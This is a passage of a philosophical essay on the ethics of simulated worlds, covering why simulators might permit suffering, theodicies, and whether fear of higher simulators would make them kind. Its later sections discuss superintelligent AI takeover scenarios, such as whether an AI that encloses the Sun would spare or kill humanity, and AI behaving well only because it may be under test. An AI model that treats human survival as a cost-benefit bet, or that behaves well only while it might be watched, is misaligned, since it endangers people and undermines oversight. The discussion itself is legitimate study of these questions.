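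Outsiders would find such harm hard to detect. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds entirely within a computer. They think regulators may have to monitor even an AI's private thoughts, perhaps by sending in a digital inspector that reports any crime and then erases its memory of the visit. People inside a simulation can't ask for such an inspector, so they would have to hope that somebody at the simulator's level of reality sends one.

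### Entertainment

Hanson's *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) suggests that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for storytelling and entertainment. Greene doubts that our own simulation, if we live in one, is more likely to be for entertainment than for research. Greene's reason is that one or a few runs are enough to entertain somebody, while research into what might have happened takes a great many.

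Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, created for one guest from the future. It lasts a single night and contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few who are visible from it. If the guest goes for a walk, the simulator might erase everyone at the party and replace them with people in the street. If the guest gets bored, the simulator might end the simulation. Some people in the background might be very simple programs that wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did.

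People who watch a simulation for entertainment want drama more than accuracy. Hanson advises people who want to keep their simulation running to be funny, violent, pathetic or heroic, and to keep the famous people around them interested. He even thinks martyrdom might be good for them, if their story is so compelling that others want to simulate them too. This may be good advice for someone who mainly wants to exist, but a popular martyr would suffer and die again in every simulation.

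A simulator that cares a little has more room for kindness in entertainment than in research, because a convincing performance will satisfy the audience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment, but that a contented digital actor could play a grieving widow, as human actors do. They exclude a kind of "method acting" in which the actor is comfortable but its mind contains a model of the widow that really suffers. An indifferent simulator would have no reason to prefer the actor unless the actor needed less computing power or gave a better show. It could still give simulated people pleasant lives if the audience wanted a comedy or a holiday in a happy village.

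### Training and testing minds

A simulator might run a world to produce minds or to find out what they are like. Turchin and colleagues mention simulations used to confine a new AI, to generate data for training one, or to let a self-improving AI test new versions of itself for safety.

A test of honesty works best if the person doesn't know about it, so the simulator has to deceive whoever it is testing. It will probably also intervene often, because ordinary life gives few people the chance to show what they would do with something such as control of a nuclear arsenal. Once the test is over, the simulator has no further use for the simulated world, though it may want to keep the mind it tested. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI that emerged in such a simulation might merge with its creator, and that the creator might switch off or punish a malevolent one.

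How much pain a simulation contains depends on what the simulator wants from it. If it wants good mathematics, it has a reason to keep its mathematicians healthy and free from worry. If it wants to know whether someone is brave or compassionate, it has to put somebody in danger or in need. But only the person being tested has to be conscious. In a test of compassion, the beggar at that person's door can be an unconscious figure, as long as he is convincing.

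Hanson also considers simulators who enjoy playing a moral God, rewarding and punishing people for how they lived. Anyone who suspects this should try to live a praiseworthy life, but first has to work out what the simulators would praise. Hanson notes that simulators who play God would be inconsistent if they put much emphasis on humility.

### Reviving the dead

Reviving the dead is the only one of the five purposes meant to benefit the inhabitants, but it may leave most of their suffering in place. Turchin and colleagues describe a superintelligence that uses the records people have left of themselves to simulate the whole world they lived in, filling the gaps in its knowledge with random details. The people live through their original lives again, and when they die they wake up in a more interesting world.

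If a simulation is meant to revive the dead, it includes their pain because that pain helped make them who they were. If a woman survived a famine as a child, a copy of her with no memory of it may not be the same person. Writing the memory directly into her brain might not spare her the famine. Chalmers (2024), discussing a different question in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that even fake memories have to come from somewhere, and that the obvious way to generate them is to simulate the people and places they are about. Unless a superintelligence knows a better way, it can revive the woman only by putting her through the famine again.

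The simulator might also care about very few of the people it simulates. Suppose a superintelligence serves a man who misses his grandmother. To give her accurate memories, it has to simulate her whole village, including the famine in which she and her neighbours starved. It then revives the grandmother and deletes the neighbours.

### When the run ends

Most purposes don't take long to achieve. Turchin and colleagues think that a simulation of the period in which a civilisation either destroys itself or builds a superintelligence might begin around 1900 and cover about 150 years. They conclude that if we live in any of the most likely types of simulation other than a revival, it will probably end within hundreds of years.

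Greene argues that the inhabitants could also cause their simulation to end. If they run ancestor simulations of their own, the simulator's hardware has to run those too, along with any further simulations inside them. Programmers usually stop a program that will never finish or that is using up the computer's resources. The simulator could instead alter the program, for example by making the inhabitants lose interest in simulations. But altered people may no longer behave as unsimulated people would, which would make the run useless for research.

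Greene shows what this means for anyone who might run such simulations by describing Margaret, a computer scientist whose program will simulate her own past millions of times. The program stops any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations herself, and lets the other simulated Margarets live out a natural lifespan. Just before starting it, she realises that she may be one of the simulated Margarets. Greene sets the value of running the program at 1 if she is in base reality and −1 if she is in a simulation, and the value of not running it at 0 either way.

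The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so if she decides to run the program, the original probably did too. With a million simulations, her chance of being the original would then be about one in a million, and the expected value of running the program would be almost exactly −1. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats her choice as evidence about her situation. Causal decision theory considers only the choice's effects, and some of its supporters would say that it gives Margaret no stable answer. Her confidence that running the program would kill her should rise as she becomes surer that she will run it, and fall as she becomes surer that she won't.

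Greene finds no convincing reason to think our own case is different, and so tentatively concludes that we should believe we are in base reality and should not create ancestor simulations. Turchin and colleagues reply that some civilisations would accept the risk, and that the argument is weaker if the simulators are nothing like us.

A simulation could also become useless if its inhabitants discovered that they were simulated. Physicists have proposed looking for signs of a computational grid in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Physicists would learn very little from finding no signs, because a good simulation might not show any, but if they found some, the researcher running the simulation may stop it, unless it was meant to study how people react to that discovery.

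The Slate Star Codex post *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) takes a calmer view, pointing out that simulators would have to be watching us to notice that we had discovered the simulation. Then they could do something less drastic than ending the world. Bostrom notes that they could fake the measurements, edit the memories of anyone who saw something suspicious, or go back to a save point. Faking one measurement changes history much less than the discovery would, so even a simulator that cares only about accuracy would rather deceive its inhabitants than delete them. Bostrom sees no similar danger in philosophical arguments about simulation, because people in unsimulated civilisations make them too.

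Ending a simulation also does not necessarily end the lives of the people in it. Bostrom says this of simulators who shut down a civilisation for using too much computing power, and he considers an afterlife in another simulation, or at another level of reality, a real possibility. Greene compares hoping to be uploaded to paradise with "speculative theology". He sees no reliable way to predict what simulators would feel obliged to do, because people today disagree so widely about morality.

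Still, a simulator that cares only slightly about the people it simulates might keep them alive after a run ends, while an indifferent one would use the computing power for something else. Removing suffering from a forecast makes it less accurate, but keeping people alive afterwards takes only computing power. By the higher of Bostrom's estimates, 8 billion brains require about 10^27 operations a second. The planet-sized computer described earlier could support that many survivors from each of a hundred million finished runs with less than a ten-millionth of its power. A simulator that included a world war for accuracy might therefore still give the survivors long and pleasant lives afterwards.

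### Whether a simulated life can be good

Chalmers argues that we can live a good life in a simulation. He thinks that if we are in one, the objects around us are still real, though they are made of bits. He is inclined to believe that life in a simulated world is roughly as good as life in an unsimulated one with the same structure and corresponding minds. The two worlds he compares are alike in nearly every other way, so we can't infer from the comparison what kinds of worlds simulators tend to make.

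Schwitzgebel hopes we aren't simulated, partly because a simulation might be very small. It might contain a single city with a false screen at its edge, or have begun today with fossils and childhood memories already in place. He thinks that if we are simulated, the chance of something like this is substantial, and suggests 10%, 50% and 90% as possible figures. His main reason is that small simulations probably need fewer resources. The simulations we run today are mostly small, and planet-sized ones, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate.

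Chalmers replies that a small world is harder to simulate than it sounds. If he returns to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, the simulator needed a detailed model of San Francisco to produce them. If New Yorkers make video calls to people all over the world, the simulator presumably has to simulate those people too. The strength of this reply depends on the simulation's purpose. Simulating a party for Hanson's guest requires only one building for one night, but forecasting what a technological species will build may require simulating most of a planet.

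Schwitzgebel's other reason applies even if the simulated world is large and lasting. A child's death from neglect is worse than the same death in an unforeseeable accident. If somebody made our world and could improve it, then its tooth decay and genocides reflect cruelty or disregard, unless some purpose justifies them. He would rather we lived on "a large, stable rock" than in a simulation. This is a serious complaint about the simulator, but it doesn't show that simulated people have worse lives, since the same pain would hurt just as much in an unsimulated world.

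Even a kind simulator might create a bad world. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might make worlds with only one conscious person in them, because this would be more efficient or more ethical. Chalmers agrees that ethical simulators might prefer nearly everyone to be unconscious, since this would prevent needless suffering. But the one conscious person might be a man whose wife is unconscious and has never felt anything for him. Chalmers accepts that this possibility may give each of us some reason to hope we aren't simulated, but he thinks the reason is fairly weak because so few conscious people would live in such worlds.

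## Whether a caring superintelligence would create a world with suffering

A simulator that cares about its inhabitants may also want other things, and may let people suffer to get them. Unlike an indifferent simulator, it would do so reluctantly, and a superintelligence should be very good at getting what it wants without the suffering. Anyone who excuses a caring simulator for a world like ours therefore has to explain why it could not have achieved its aims with less suffering.

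### Whether advanced civilisations would ban ancestor simulations

Bostrom raised the possibility in 2003 that advanced civilisations all come to believe that running ancestor simulations is wrong because the simulated people suffer. But he noted that it isn't clear to us that creating a human race is wrong, since we tend to think humanity's existence has great ethical value. Civilisations would also have to stop individuals who disagreed from running the simulations.

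In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, Saad (2023) gives rough estimates of what our own civilisation might do if large simulations with conscious minds become feasible. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that someone will deliberately run them on a large scale, and about a 40% chance that someone will do so without believing that the minds are conscious. Both could happen. He gives only about a 5% chance to a ban that humans enforce everywhere. These are guesses, but the low figure for a ban seems right, since one person with a big enough computer could break it.

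A superintelligence in control of its whole civilisation could enforce a ban on the simulations much more easily, since it would only have to decide not to run them and prevent anyone else from doing so. Its choice would then depend on whether it shared Bostrom's doubt that creating a human race is wrong. We can be glad that humanity exists and still think that nobody should create a second humanity with the same plagues.

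### Pearce's case against recreating the past

David Pearce expects our descendants to abolish the biological basis of suffering. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he answers the objection that they would bring suffering back by simulating their ancestors. He thinks the idea sounds harmless only because we call it "running an ancestor simulation". We could equally ask, he argues, whether our descendants are likely to recreate Auschwitz, slavery and witch-burning, with victims who feel everything. He adds that today we would lock up anyone who announced such a plan.

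Pearce argues that a simulator that wanted to create good lives could use its computers to run a paradise instead of a world like ours. Unless computing power is infinite, simulating one world uses resources that could simulate another. He is responding to the objection that most people value their lives despite the world's tragedies, so a like-minded superintelligence might be justified in creating more such lives. We care for sick children without setting out to create more of them, and Pearce suspects that our belief that life as we know it is worth creating is partly a bias towards whatever already exists.

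The opportunity cost is a very good argument that a simulator whose only purpose is to give people good lives wouldn't create a world with suffering. The argument is much weaker if the simulator wants something a paradise can't provide, such as an accurate forecast of a war.

Pearce also expects smarter beings to have more empathy. He thinks failing to appreciate what others experience is an intellectual limitation, and finds it inconceivable that beings with any idea of what it is like to burn as a witch would set out to make it happen again. But as discussed earlier, a mind can understand pain perfectly without being moved by it, so this doesn't show that intelligence produces kindness. The argument works better for a simulator that already cares. People who care about famine victims often do little for them because the victims are far away and hard to imagine, and a superintelligence wouldn't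 face those obstacles.

Pearce argues that if posthuman motives are as far beyond us as ours are beyond beetles, we have no grounds for expecting posthumans to run ancestor simulations, an idea that appeals to a few people today. That is fair, but the same ignorance would prevent us from predicting that they will abolish suffering. Pearce's prediction that they will, and Facal's that simulators will treat simulated people as moral subjects, both require us to know something about posthuman values.

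### Harris's argument from self-preservation

Harris, writing in the journal *Analysis*, also thinks that advanced civilisations probably won't run ancestor simulations, but his argument doesn't depend on those civilisations being ethical. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* develops Greene's point that anyone who runs such simulations risks being deleted.

The computers in base reality have to support every nested simulation. Their power is finite, so somebody will eventually start a simulation that exceeds it, which Harris calls a "back-breaking simulation", and whole worlds may disappear. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is in base reality therefore has a strong reason not to start running simulations. Keeping them small may not protect it, because the people inside might create the back-breaking simulation themselves. Simulators closer to base reality might also protect themselves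 by shutting down any world that starts running simulations.

Humans risk their own survival with nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris attributes this largely to ignorance and the difficulty of collective action. Each country may gain from a policy that is bad for everyone if all countries adopt it. But a civilisation has a reason to avoid simulations even if no other civilisation avoids them. Harris allows that simulations might be useful for gathering intelligence, but suggests that shorter ones without conscious people could serve the same purpose.

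The argument is weaker for simulations that end before anyone inside can build another. A forecaster that wants to know what kind of superintelligence a species will build can end its simulation before that point, so it never has to support a second layer. And if Harris is right, fear would restrain indifferent superintelligences as well as caring ones. If fear stopped 99% of each, the proportion of simulated people with a caring simulator would stay the same.

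### Lives that are good on balance

The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear asked in a LessWrong essay whether our simulators could be good people, meaning people who don't substantially harm others without a strong enough justification. In the essay, somebody complains to their simulator, as Job complained to God. The simulator asks whether they would rather never have existed, and they admit that they wouldn't. She explains that she has a limited budget, which she receives only because the simulation serves some scientific or other purpose, and that she would lose it if she used it to create blissful lives. The alternative to this life was no life, so she doesn't see how she has wronged anyone.

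This defence doesn't cover a baby who is born in pain and dies within a week. The simulator says she has made every life worth living, perhaps by simulating the most miserable ones only sparsely or by adding an afterlife. Failing that, she claims that humanity as a whole has more good experiences than bad, but other people's happiness doesn't help the baby.

The defence seems too easy even for lives that are worth living. Suppose a couple have a son only because they need a farmhand, and work him so hard that his life is barely worth living. If he complains, they can't justify how they treat him by saying they wouldn't otherwise have had him, because they could have had him and treated him better.

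The simulator in the essay says she can't treat people better because somebody else controls her budget. Nobody else controls the budget of a superintelligence that makes its own decisions. Its resources are still limited, but if it says it lacks the resources to make people happier, it means it would rather use them for something else. Many improvements would also need hardly any resources. Simulating a brain with a toothache probably takes about as much computing power as simulating one without. So a caring simulator would remove the toothache unless the toothache served some purpose.

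### Knowledge that prevents greater harm

The most promising purpose is to learn something that prevents even more suffering. Saad suggests that researchers could simulate many variations of the 21st century to see how often nuclear war breaks out. Before anyone builds a new technology, they could also simulate it to find out whether it tends to destroy civilisations.

Such research could do more good than harm even if the simulated people suffered. Saad imagines a psychological treatment that reduces future suffering by 1%. If 100 trillion people will live in the future and suffer equally, the treatment would prevent as much suffering as a trillion of them would experience without it. A simulation of 10 billion people would contain only a hundredth as many. A simulator that simply adds up welfare would run the simulation if it were the only way to discover the treatment.

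Saad's example is actually meant to show the value of tests in which nobody suffers. He proposes replacing some experiments on humans and animals with simulations, and mentions a case in which computer models predicted drugs' toxicity to the human heart better than animal experiments did. The simulated subjects could be unconscious, or have only pleasant experiences, or give their consent. He wasn't writing about how to improve ancestor simulations, but a caring superintelligence that wanted to study a civilisation could consider the same three options:

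- **Unconscious subjects** might be enough, as they might be for a forecaster. Pearce asks why posthumans wouldn't simulate their ancestors' behaviour in the way we simulate the weather, where nothing gets wet.
- **Subjects with only pleasant experiences** might do for testing a vaccine. They would be little use for studying a war, where suffering affects the outcome.
- **Consenting subjects** would have to know what they were agreeing to. They would then have to forget it, so that they behaved naturally.

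Even a superintelligence might find that none of these works. Saad points out that it would have limited computing power and couldn't work out the exact future of a society from fundamental physics, so it might still need simulations as approximations. But a caring simulator could limit its use of conscious, suffering people to questions it couldn't answer any other way, and stop once it had its answer. It is hard to think of a question that would require all the suffering in human history.

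### Gualeni's excuses for good creators

Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, assumes that a technologically advanced civilisation is probably morally advanced too, and would see protecting any being with interests of its own as a basic duty, whatever that being was made of. He calls this the "posthuman morality hypothesis". He then looks for a theodicy, an explanation of how a good creator could allow evil, and finds that much depends on how well the creators can control their simulation.

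Creators with imperfect control might not have expected anyone in the simulation to matter morally. Ours could be the first simulation in which such beings evolved. After seeing what happened to us, the creators would not be allowed to run another, but they might regard switching ours off as genocide. Or they might have expected some suffering and judged that the knowledge gained from the simulation would do enough good to outweigh it.

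A caring superintelligence might not have foreseen the suffering if ours was the first such simulation, but that excuse covers only one of a civilisation's simulations. Even then, a superintelligence should have expected suffering. If its makers evolved, it would know from their history that evolution produces animals that eat one another alive. And once it noticed the suffering, it could do many things short of switching the world off, such as eliminating malaria.

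Gualeni describes a more ingenious case in which the creators can't intervene. They might have built our universe as a timeless object, computed all at once and containing every event in its history. Time would be a feature of our experience and not of the simulation. The creators could inspect the universe only once it was complete, when it would already contain all our pain. Any change would produce a different simulation and leave our experiences as they were. This would excuse them for not helping us, but not for choosing to build the world this way. A caring superintelligence that didn't know how much suffering to expect would have a strong reason to compute the world step by step, so that it could stop the simulation.

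Gualeni argues that creators with complete knowledge and control would probably have nothing to learn from our suffering. Even if they did, they could edit it out afterwards or rewind the simulation, so that for us it would never have happened. Since we do suffer, he thinks our creators are unlikely to be both benevolent and in complete control, unless they have forgotten about us and left the simulation running.

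A simulator can't undo suffering by editing it out afterward. If a man spends a night in agony and the simulator then deletes his memory of it, he still suffered. The same is true if the simulator rewinds the world and runs a painless version, because the first version has already run. A caring simulator with full control would therefore have to prevent pain before anyone felt it. We could also be living in a version that our creators intend to erase, so our suffering isn't evidence against such editing.

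### Pain that is only apparent

A caring superintelligence could create a world that only seems to contain suffering by giving people false memories. Bostrom describes simulators who skip parts of people's lives and fill the gaps with memories of what would typically have happened. This suggests a solution to the problem of evil that he calls farfetched, which is that nobody ever suffers and all our memories of suffering are illusions. He notes that we can take this seriously only when we aren't suffering.

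Philosophy Bear makes the more modest point that if we live in a simulation, some of the past evils we blame on our simulator may never have happened. For example, the simulation may have begun in 1950, in which case nobody in it fought in the world wars. There could also be more suffering than we see, since a simulator could hide suffering as easily as invent it.

False memories may also be painful. If a simulator gives a woman memories of losing a child who never existed, she still grieves. No child suffered the illness, but from the moment her conscious life begins, the woman suffers as much as she would if the memories were true. To prevent her grief, the simulator would have to leave out the memory or make her unconscious whenever she thought of the child.

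### Compensation, variety and consent

A simulator might compensate people after they die. Philosophy Bear suggests that if death harms people, benign simulators would probably provide an afterlife, and that they might have a special duty to those whose lives weren't worth living. A long and happy afterlife could easily outweigh a short and painful life, but it wouldn't explain why the pain was necessary.

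Philosophy Bear offers one explanation based on "diversity utilitarianism", the view that happy lives add less value the more they resemble one another. A simulator with this view would first create every sufficiently different person who could grow up in a paradise. After that, it would create people who grew up in worse conditions, such as ours, and move them to a pleasant afterlife when they died.

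A simulator probably wouldn't run out of different happy lives to create. Philosophy Bear cites Chalmers's claim that a kilogram of matter could simulate 100 years of life for 10 billion people, and gives the galaxy's mass as 1.5 trillion suns. That is about 3 × 10^42 kilograms (the essay says 10^40), enough for 3 × 10^52 lives of a century each. But just 175 independent yes-or-no differences between happy lives, such as whether a person plays the violin, give about 4.8 × 10^52 combinations, more than the galaxy could simulate. Two lives that differed only in whether the person played the violin might not be different enough to count. A stricter standard would require more than 175 features, but human lives differ in far more ways than that. As Philosophy Bear says, we don't know how much diversity such a simulator would want or how to measure it, but it would have to be very demanding to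 need our world.

Another explanation draws on the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted to bring back everyone who had ever died. Because historical records are incomplete, a simulator with this aim might have to make a vast number of attempts to get a good approximation of each person. This weakens the explanation, because the extra attempts add suffering. If recreating one famine victim takes a thousand attempts, 999 other people also go through the famine, and a simulator that cared about its inhabitants would have to care about them too.

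Philosophy Bear suggests that we might have consented to enter the simulation and then forgotten, or that we would consent if we knew the reasons for it. Actual consent would be a very good excuse, but a person who agreed and then lost all memory of their former life may not be the same person who suffers. Hypothetical consent is easier to claim, but a superintelligence that relied on it would also have to respect hypothetical refusals. It could probably predict who would refuse and leave them out or replace them with unconscious figures. Some people wish they had never been born, and at least some of them would presumably still wish it after hearing the simulator's reasons.

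### Stopping when the suffering becomes too great

Saad considers whether simulators might shut down a simulation for moral reasons. Since a shutdown would be a catastrophe for the inhabitants, he expects the simulators to do it only because of something else very bad, such as suffering. If so, our risk of extinction may be higher than we think, and our risk of extreme suffering lower.

If our world has such a limit, it is high enough to have allowed the Black Death, so it does little for most people who suffer. A simulator that watches for unbearable suffering could also intervene before the limit was reached. If it can detect a plague, it can cure it without destroying the world.

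Simulators might still prefer shutdown in some cases. Saad imagines a future in which we create digital minds whose suffering no amount of good could compensate for, or launch probes that spread simple life across the galaxy and so repeat the horrors of evolution. He warns that anyone inside who wants to trigger a shutdown should be slow to act, because a better option might appear. He compares this to staying on a slowly leaking ship in case somebody repairs it. The simulator has less need to keep the simulation running, because it can pause everything without hurting anyone inside and take as long as it likes to decide.

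### Caring simulators that make mistakes

All these excuses apply only if the simulator knows its inhabitants suffer. Saad describes several ways a superintelligence could fail to notice. It might wrongly classify the minds in its own computations as unconscious, or mistake bad experiences for good ones. He mentions that OpenAI once accidentally trained its language model GPT-2 to produce negative text because somebody had reversed a sign, and the developers were asleep while the training ran.

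A superintelligence would be less likely to confuse pain with pleasure, since the people it simulates scream and run away from pain. But it might still believe, as many people do, that programs can't feel, and regard our complaints as accurate imitations of what its ancestors said. It would then run our world without hesitation, even though the welfare of every conscious being was among its goals.

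This excuse seems better than most of the others because it explains why the simulator didn't look for a less painful way. But a careful superintelligence would allow for the possibility that we are conscious. If it put the chance at even 1%, simulating 10 billion people would involve the same expected suffering as simulating 100 million people who are certainly conscious, so it would need a fairly important reason to run the simulation.

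### The argument from deception

Philosophy Bear also considers an argument based on deception rather than pain. A good simulator wouldn't deceive people. If we live in a simulation, our world tends to make us think we don't, so our simulators aren't good.

Philosophy Bear finds this argument relatively weak, because even a modest justification could excuse simulators for not telling us. That seems right in most cases. A simulator with a good enough reason to let people starve almost certainly has a good enough reason to keep quiet. The deception is more serious when people make sacrifices because of it. A doctor who devotes her life to treating patients without knowing they are unconscious figures would have a real complaint, even if she had been happy.

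The deception also weakens other excuses. A simulator can't say we accept our suffering for its research if it has never told us about the research. If it claims we agreed before we were born, it is asking us to take responsibility for a decision it has hidden from us.

### Blaming the simulators to defend God

Some philosophers of religion have discussed the idea that the simulators are to blame for some suffering. Theists often explain moral evil, such as murder, as a consequence of the freedom God gave people. That doesn't explain natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease, which no human chooses. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) calls attempts to show that natural evil is a kind of moral evil "subsumption theodicies". In some versions, the sins of the first humans corrupted nature, and in others, fallen angels cause the disasters. In the version that Barry Dainton and Dustin Crummett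 have discussed, our universe is a simulation, and the simulators freely cause the disasters.

Dainton (2018), in *Natural Evil*, argues that natural evil seems such a serious problem for belief in God only because our science and technology are still primitive. More advanced civilisations will be able to create artificial worlds, and if one of them created ours, God didn't design our earthquakes. God could have made a world without natural evil, where free beings later chose to create a worse one.

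Saad shows how a theist could extend this idea. If our simulation is a small, unrepresentative part of reality, the rest may contain far more good and far less evil. It may also contain much better evidence that God exists, which would explain why the evidence here seems so poor.

Theists who use this defence still have to explain why God lets the simulators cause suffering. Those who think human freedom is worth the harm done by tyrants may say the same about the simulators' freedom. But that freedom would have to be worth much more, because a simulator can make billions of people suffer with no chance of overthrowing it or escaping, whereas people can overthrow a tyrant and sometimes escape him.

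Some theists say they don't have to explain natural evil because they already know that God exists. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Johnson (2011) grants them this knowledge and argues that it commits them to the "very unpalatable position" that God didn't design our universe and that the universe is most likely a computer simulation.

This defence is a problem for the inhabitants because it protects God's goodness by giving up the goodness of the simulators. It treats an earthquake as something like a crime, so anyone who accepts it must believe that the beings with direct control over our world have abused their freedom. Theists can at least add that the simulators are God's creatures too and may have to answer for what they have done.

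## Whether fear of higher powers would make an indifferent simulator kind

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a simulator might live in a simulation too, so it might have to answer to somebody even if there is no God. If nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that a simulator above them may reward or punish what they do, perhaps by moral standards. Even the civilisation that really is in base reality has this reason to behave ethically, because it can't know that nobody is above it. This creates what Bostrom called a virtuous circle, since everyone else then has more reason to expect an ethical simulator, and so more reason to behave well themselves.

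The strength of this reason depends on how many simulators act as judges. If a simulator thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is simulating it, and that one simulator in a hundred judges people by how they treat those they simulate, it should put its chance of facing such a judge at 0.5%. Fear of judgment is supposed to raise that figure by leading simulators to judge others in turn, but a simulator might treat its inhabitants well out of fear and never check how they treat the people they simulate. A simulator that runs simulations to make forecasts has a reason not to judge anyone, since people who expect a reward no longer behave naturally.

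### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies a similar idea to a single AI and calls it "anthropic capture". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) explains that an AI might behave in whatever way it expects its simulators to reward if its goals are easily satisfied and it thinks it may well be in a simulation.

A simulator with modest goals would give up little by obeying a possible higher power. Suppose it owns 100 galaxies and needs only one of them to achieve everything it wants. It can use ten others to make the people it simulates happy and lose nothing, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that a higher power is judging it is reason enough to do so. A paperclip maximizer would lose ten galaxies' worth of paperclips, so it would need a much higher chance of being judged or a much larger reward.

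Unfortunately for simulated people, the agents that want as much as possible probably also run the most simulations, so anthropic capture probably works best on the superintelligences that simulate the fewest people.

### The cosmic host

The judge doesn't have to be a simulator. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, partly because we may be in a simulation and because the universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations.

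Its members might uphold "cosmic norms", much as countries have the Geneva Convention. Members too far apart ever to meet could still coordinate if each could predict what the others would do and based its own conduct on that prediction. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognise the reasons for respecting such norms, and to comply if those reasons are prudential. If the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence already has moral motives. An indifferent simulator might have none, in which case the norms would restrain it only if breaking them had consequences.

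It is far from clear that the norms would protect simulated people, because norms that powerful agents develop among themselves may protect only powerful agents. Bostrom lists several ways influence over the norms might be divided, including one vote per civilisation, per joule of free energy or per computing operation. The inhabitants of a simulation control no energy outside it, and their simulator could claim every operation in its computer as its own. Bostrom also suggests that the norms might let members use some of their resources for idiosyncratic purposes, which might include running a world with plagues. When he discusses what the host would want from us, he tentatively counts delays in helping the people now on Earth among the less important considerations.

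A better argument for a norm that protects simulated people is that it would work as insurance. A member that thought it had a 10% chance of being simulated would gain from the norm if protection was worth more than ten times what it gave up in its own simulations. But its simulator will decide for its own reasons, so the member gains from following the norm only if the two decisions are linked, perhaps because the two reason alike or because the simulator rewards obedience.

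Fear of alien superintelligences could have a similar effect without any simulation. A commenter on the forum post discussed next suggests that they might distrust a superintelligence that had wiped out its makers, and destroy it on sight. This fear might do less to protect simulated people, because cruelty to them would be easier to hide.

### An argument from the cost of sparing the Earth

*Alignment by default* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to spare us just because it would give up very little by doing so. He imagined one that builds a shell around the Sun to capture its light. Leaving a hole so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of that light. The post suggests that the superintelligence might assign a much higher probability than that to being in a simulation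 where somebody is testing whether it will spare its creators.

Let c be the share of its income that the superintelligence gives up by sparing people, p the probability that it is in such a test, and R the value of passing, as a multiple of its income. Sparing them is worthwhile if:

p × R > (1 − p) × c

If passing is worth as much as the superintelligence's whole income, R is 1, and p has to be only slightly more than 4.5 × 10^-10. The post compares the probability directly with the cost, so it assumes a reward of roughly this size. If the reward is only ten times what it gave up, p has to be more than one in eleven, or about 9%. The reward must also be something the superintelligence wants. A paperclip maximizer that cares only about paperclips in base reality gains nothing from passing unless somebody makes paperclips there.

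The author adds that a superintelligence would refuse to lower p when it found evidence that its world was real. A test would presumably check whether an AI keeps behaving well after finding such evidence, because an AI released into the real world will find it. This is a good reason for an AI to commit itself before it looks, but a much weaker one once it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

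Commenters also thought the AI would lose more than some sunlight by sparing people. During a takeover, humans might fight back, and protecting them might slow the AI down. Survivors might later build a rival superintelligence. The author replied that the AI could let people live and still prevent them from building a rival, with negligible loss to itself.

A simulator has no need to fear its inhabitants, but if their suffering is useful, being kind to them can take much more than one part in 2.2 billion of its resources. In the earlier example, a maximizer lost 0.072% of its galaxies by leaving a world war out of a forecast, about 1.6 million times the share in Yudkowsky's example. That loss would be worth accepting for about a 0.07% chance of a reward as large as everything the maximizer owned, but not for the same chance of a modest reward. Keeping people alive after a simulation ends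 takes far fewer resources, so a frightened simulator is more likely to provide an afterlife than to leave out a war.

### Whether opposite tests cancel the argument

The main reply to the post is that the superintelligence has no particular reason to think anyone is testing it for mercy. A commenter pointed out that the test might instead be of how efficiently it uses every atom of its creators' bodies. It might also be part of a more powerful AI that is looking for the best way to get rid of humanity. Suppose tests that reward mercy have probability p, tests that reward killing people have probability q, and both offer a reward of R. Sparing people is then worthwhile only if (p − q) × R is greater than what the superintelligence gives up by doing so. If p and q are equal, the expected rewards cancel out, and it only loses by sparing them. People make the same objection to Pascal's Wager,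 the argument that we should believe in God in case he rewards believers, since there might also be a god who rewards unbelievers.

But the value of the sunlight would decide the matter only if the two probabilities were almost identical. Suppose R is 1, p is 0.1% and q is 0.09%. The difference between p and q is 0.01%, which is still more than 200,000 times the value of the sunlight. The superintelligence's choice therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of test is more likely. If tests that reward killing are more likely, it has a reason to kill people even if it gains nothing else from their deaths.

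*Alignment by default* gives a reason to favour tests of mercy. It is very implausible that anyone would run a simulation specifically to check that an AI is willing to kill its creators. In most other tests, people would die only as a side effect, and the AI could spare them with almost no loss of performance. This is a good reply for tests that reward an AI in proportion to its results. An AI scored on how much sunlight it captures, for example, would lose less than a billionth of its score by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The reply is weaker for competitions, where a tiny difference can decide who wins. One commenter gives the example of a company that tests AIs for a video game and releases whichever performs best.

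The commenter also argued that human survival is a very specific outcome, so an AI could pass most tests and still kill everyone. For instance, if the test was to achieve its goals unnoticed, it could kill everyone unnoticed. That is true, but a test that permits killing without rewarding it adds nothing to q. The author ended up "approximately completely unsure" whether the superintelligence would spare us, and counted this as good news compared with near-certain doom.

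A superintelligence has even less reason to expect a reward for mercy towards people it simulates than for mercy towards its creators. Anyone who plans to build a superintelligence has a reason to test how it treats its creators, because they would like to know whether it will kill them. It is harder to say who would test its mercy towards simulated people. Someone who cares about all conscious beings might, and so might someone who fears being simulated. But a higher simulator that wants to predict what its rivals do with their computers would watch how the lower simulator treats its inhabitants without rewarding it for anything.

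### Soares and Matolcsi on bargains between distant agents

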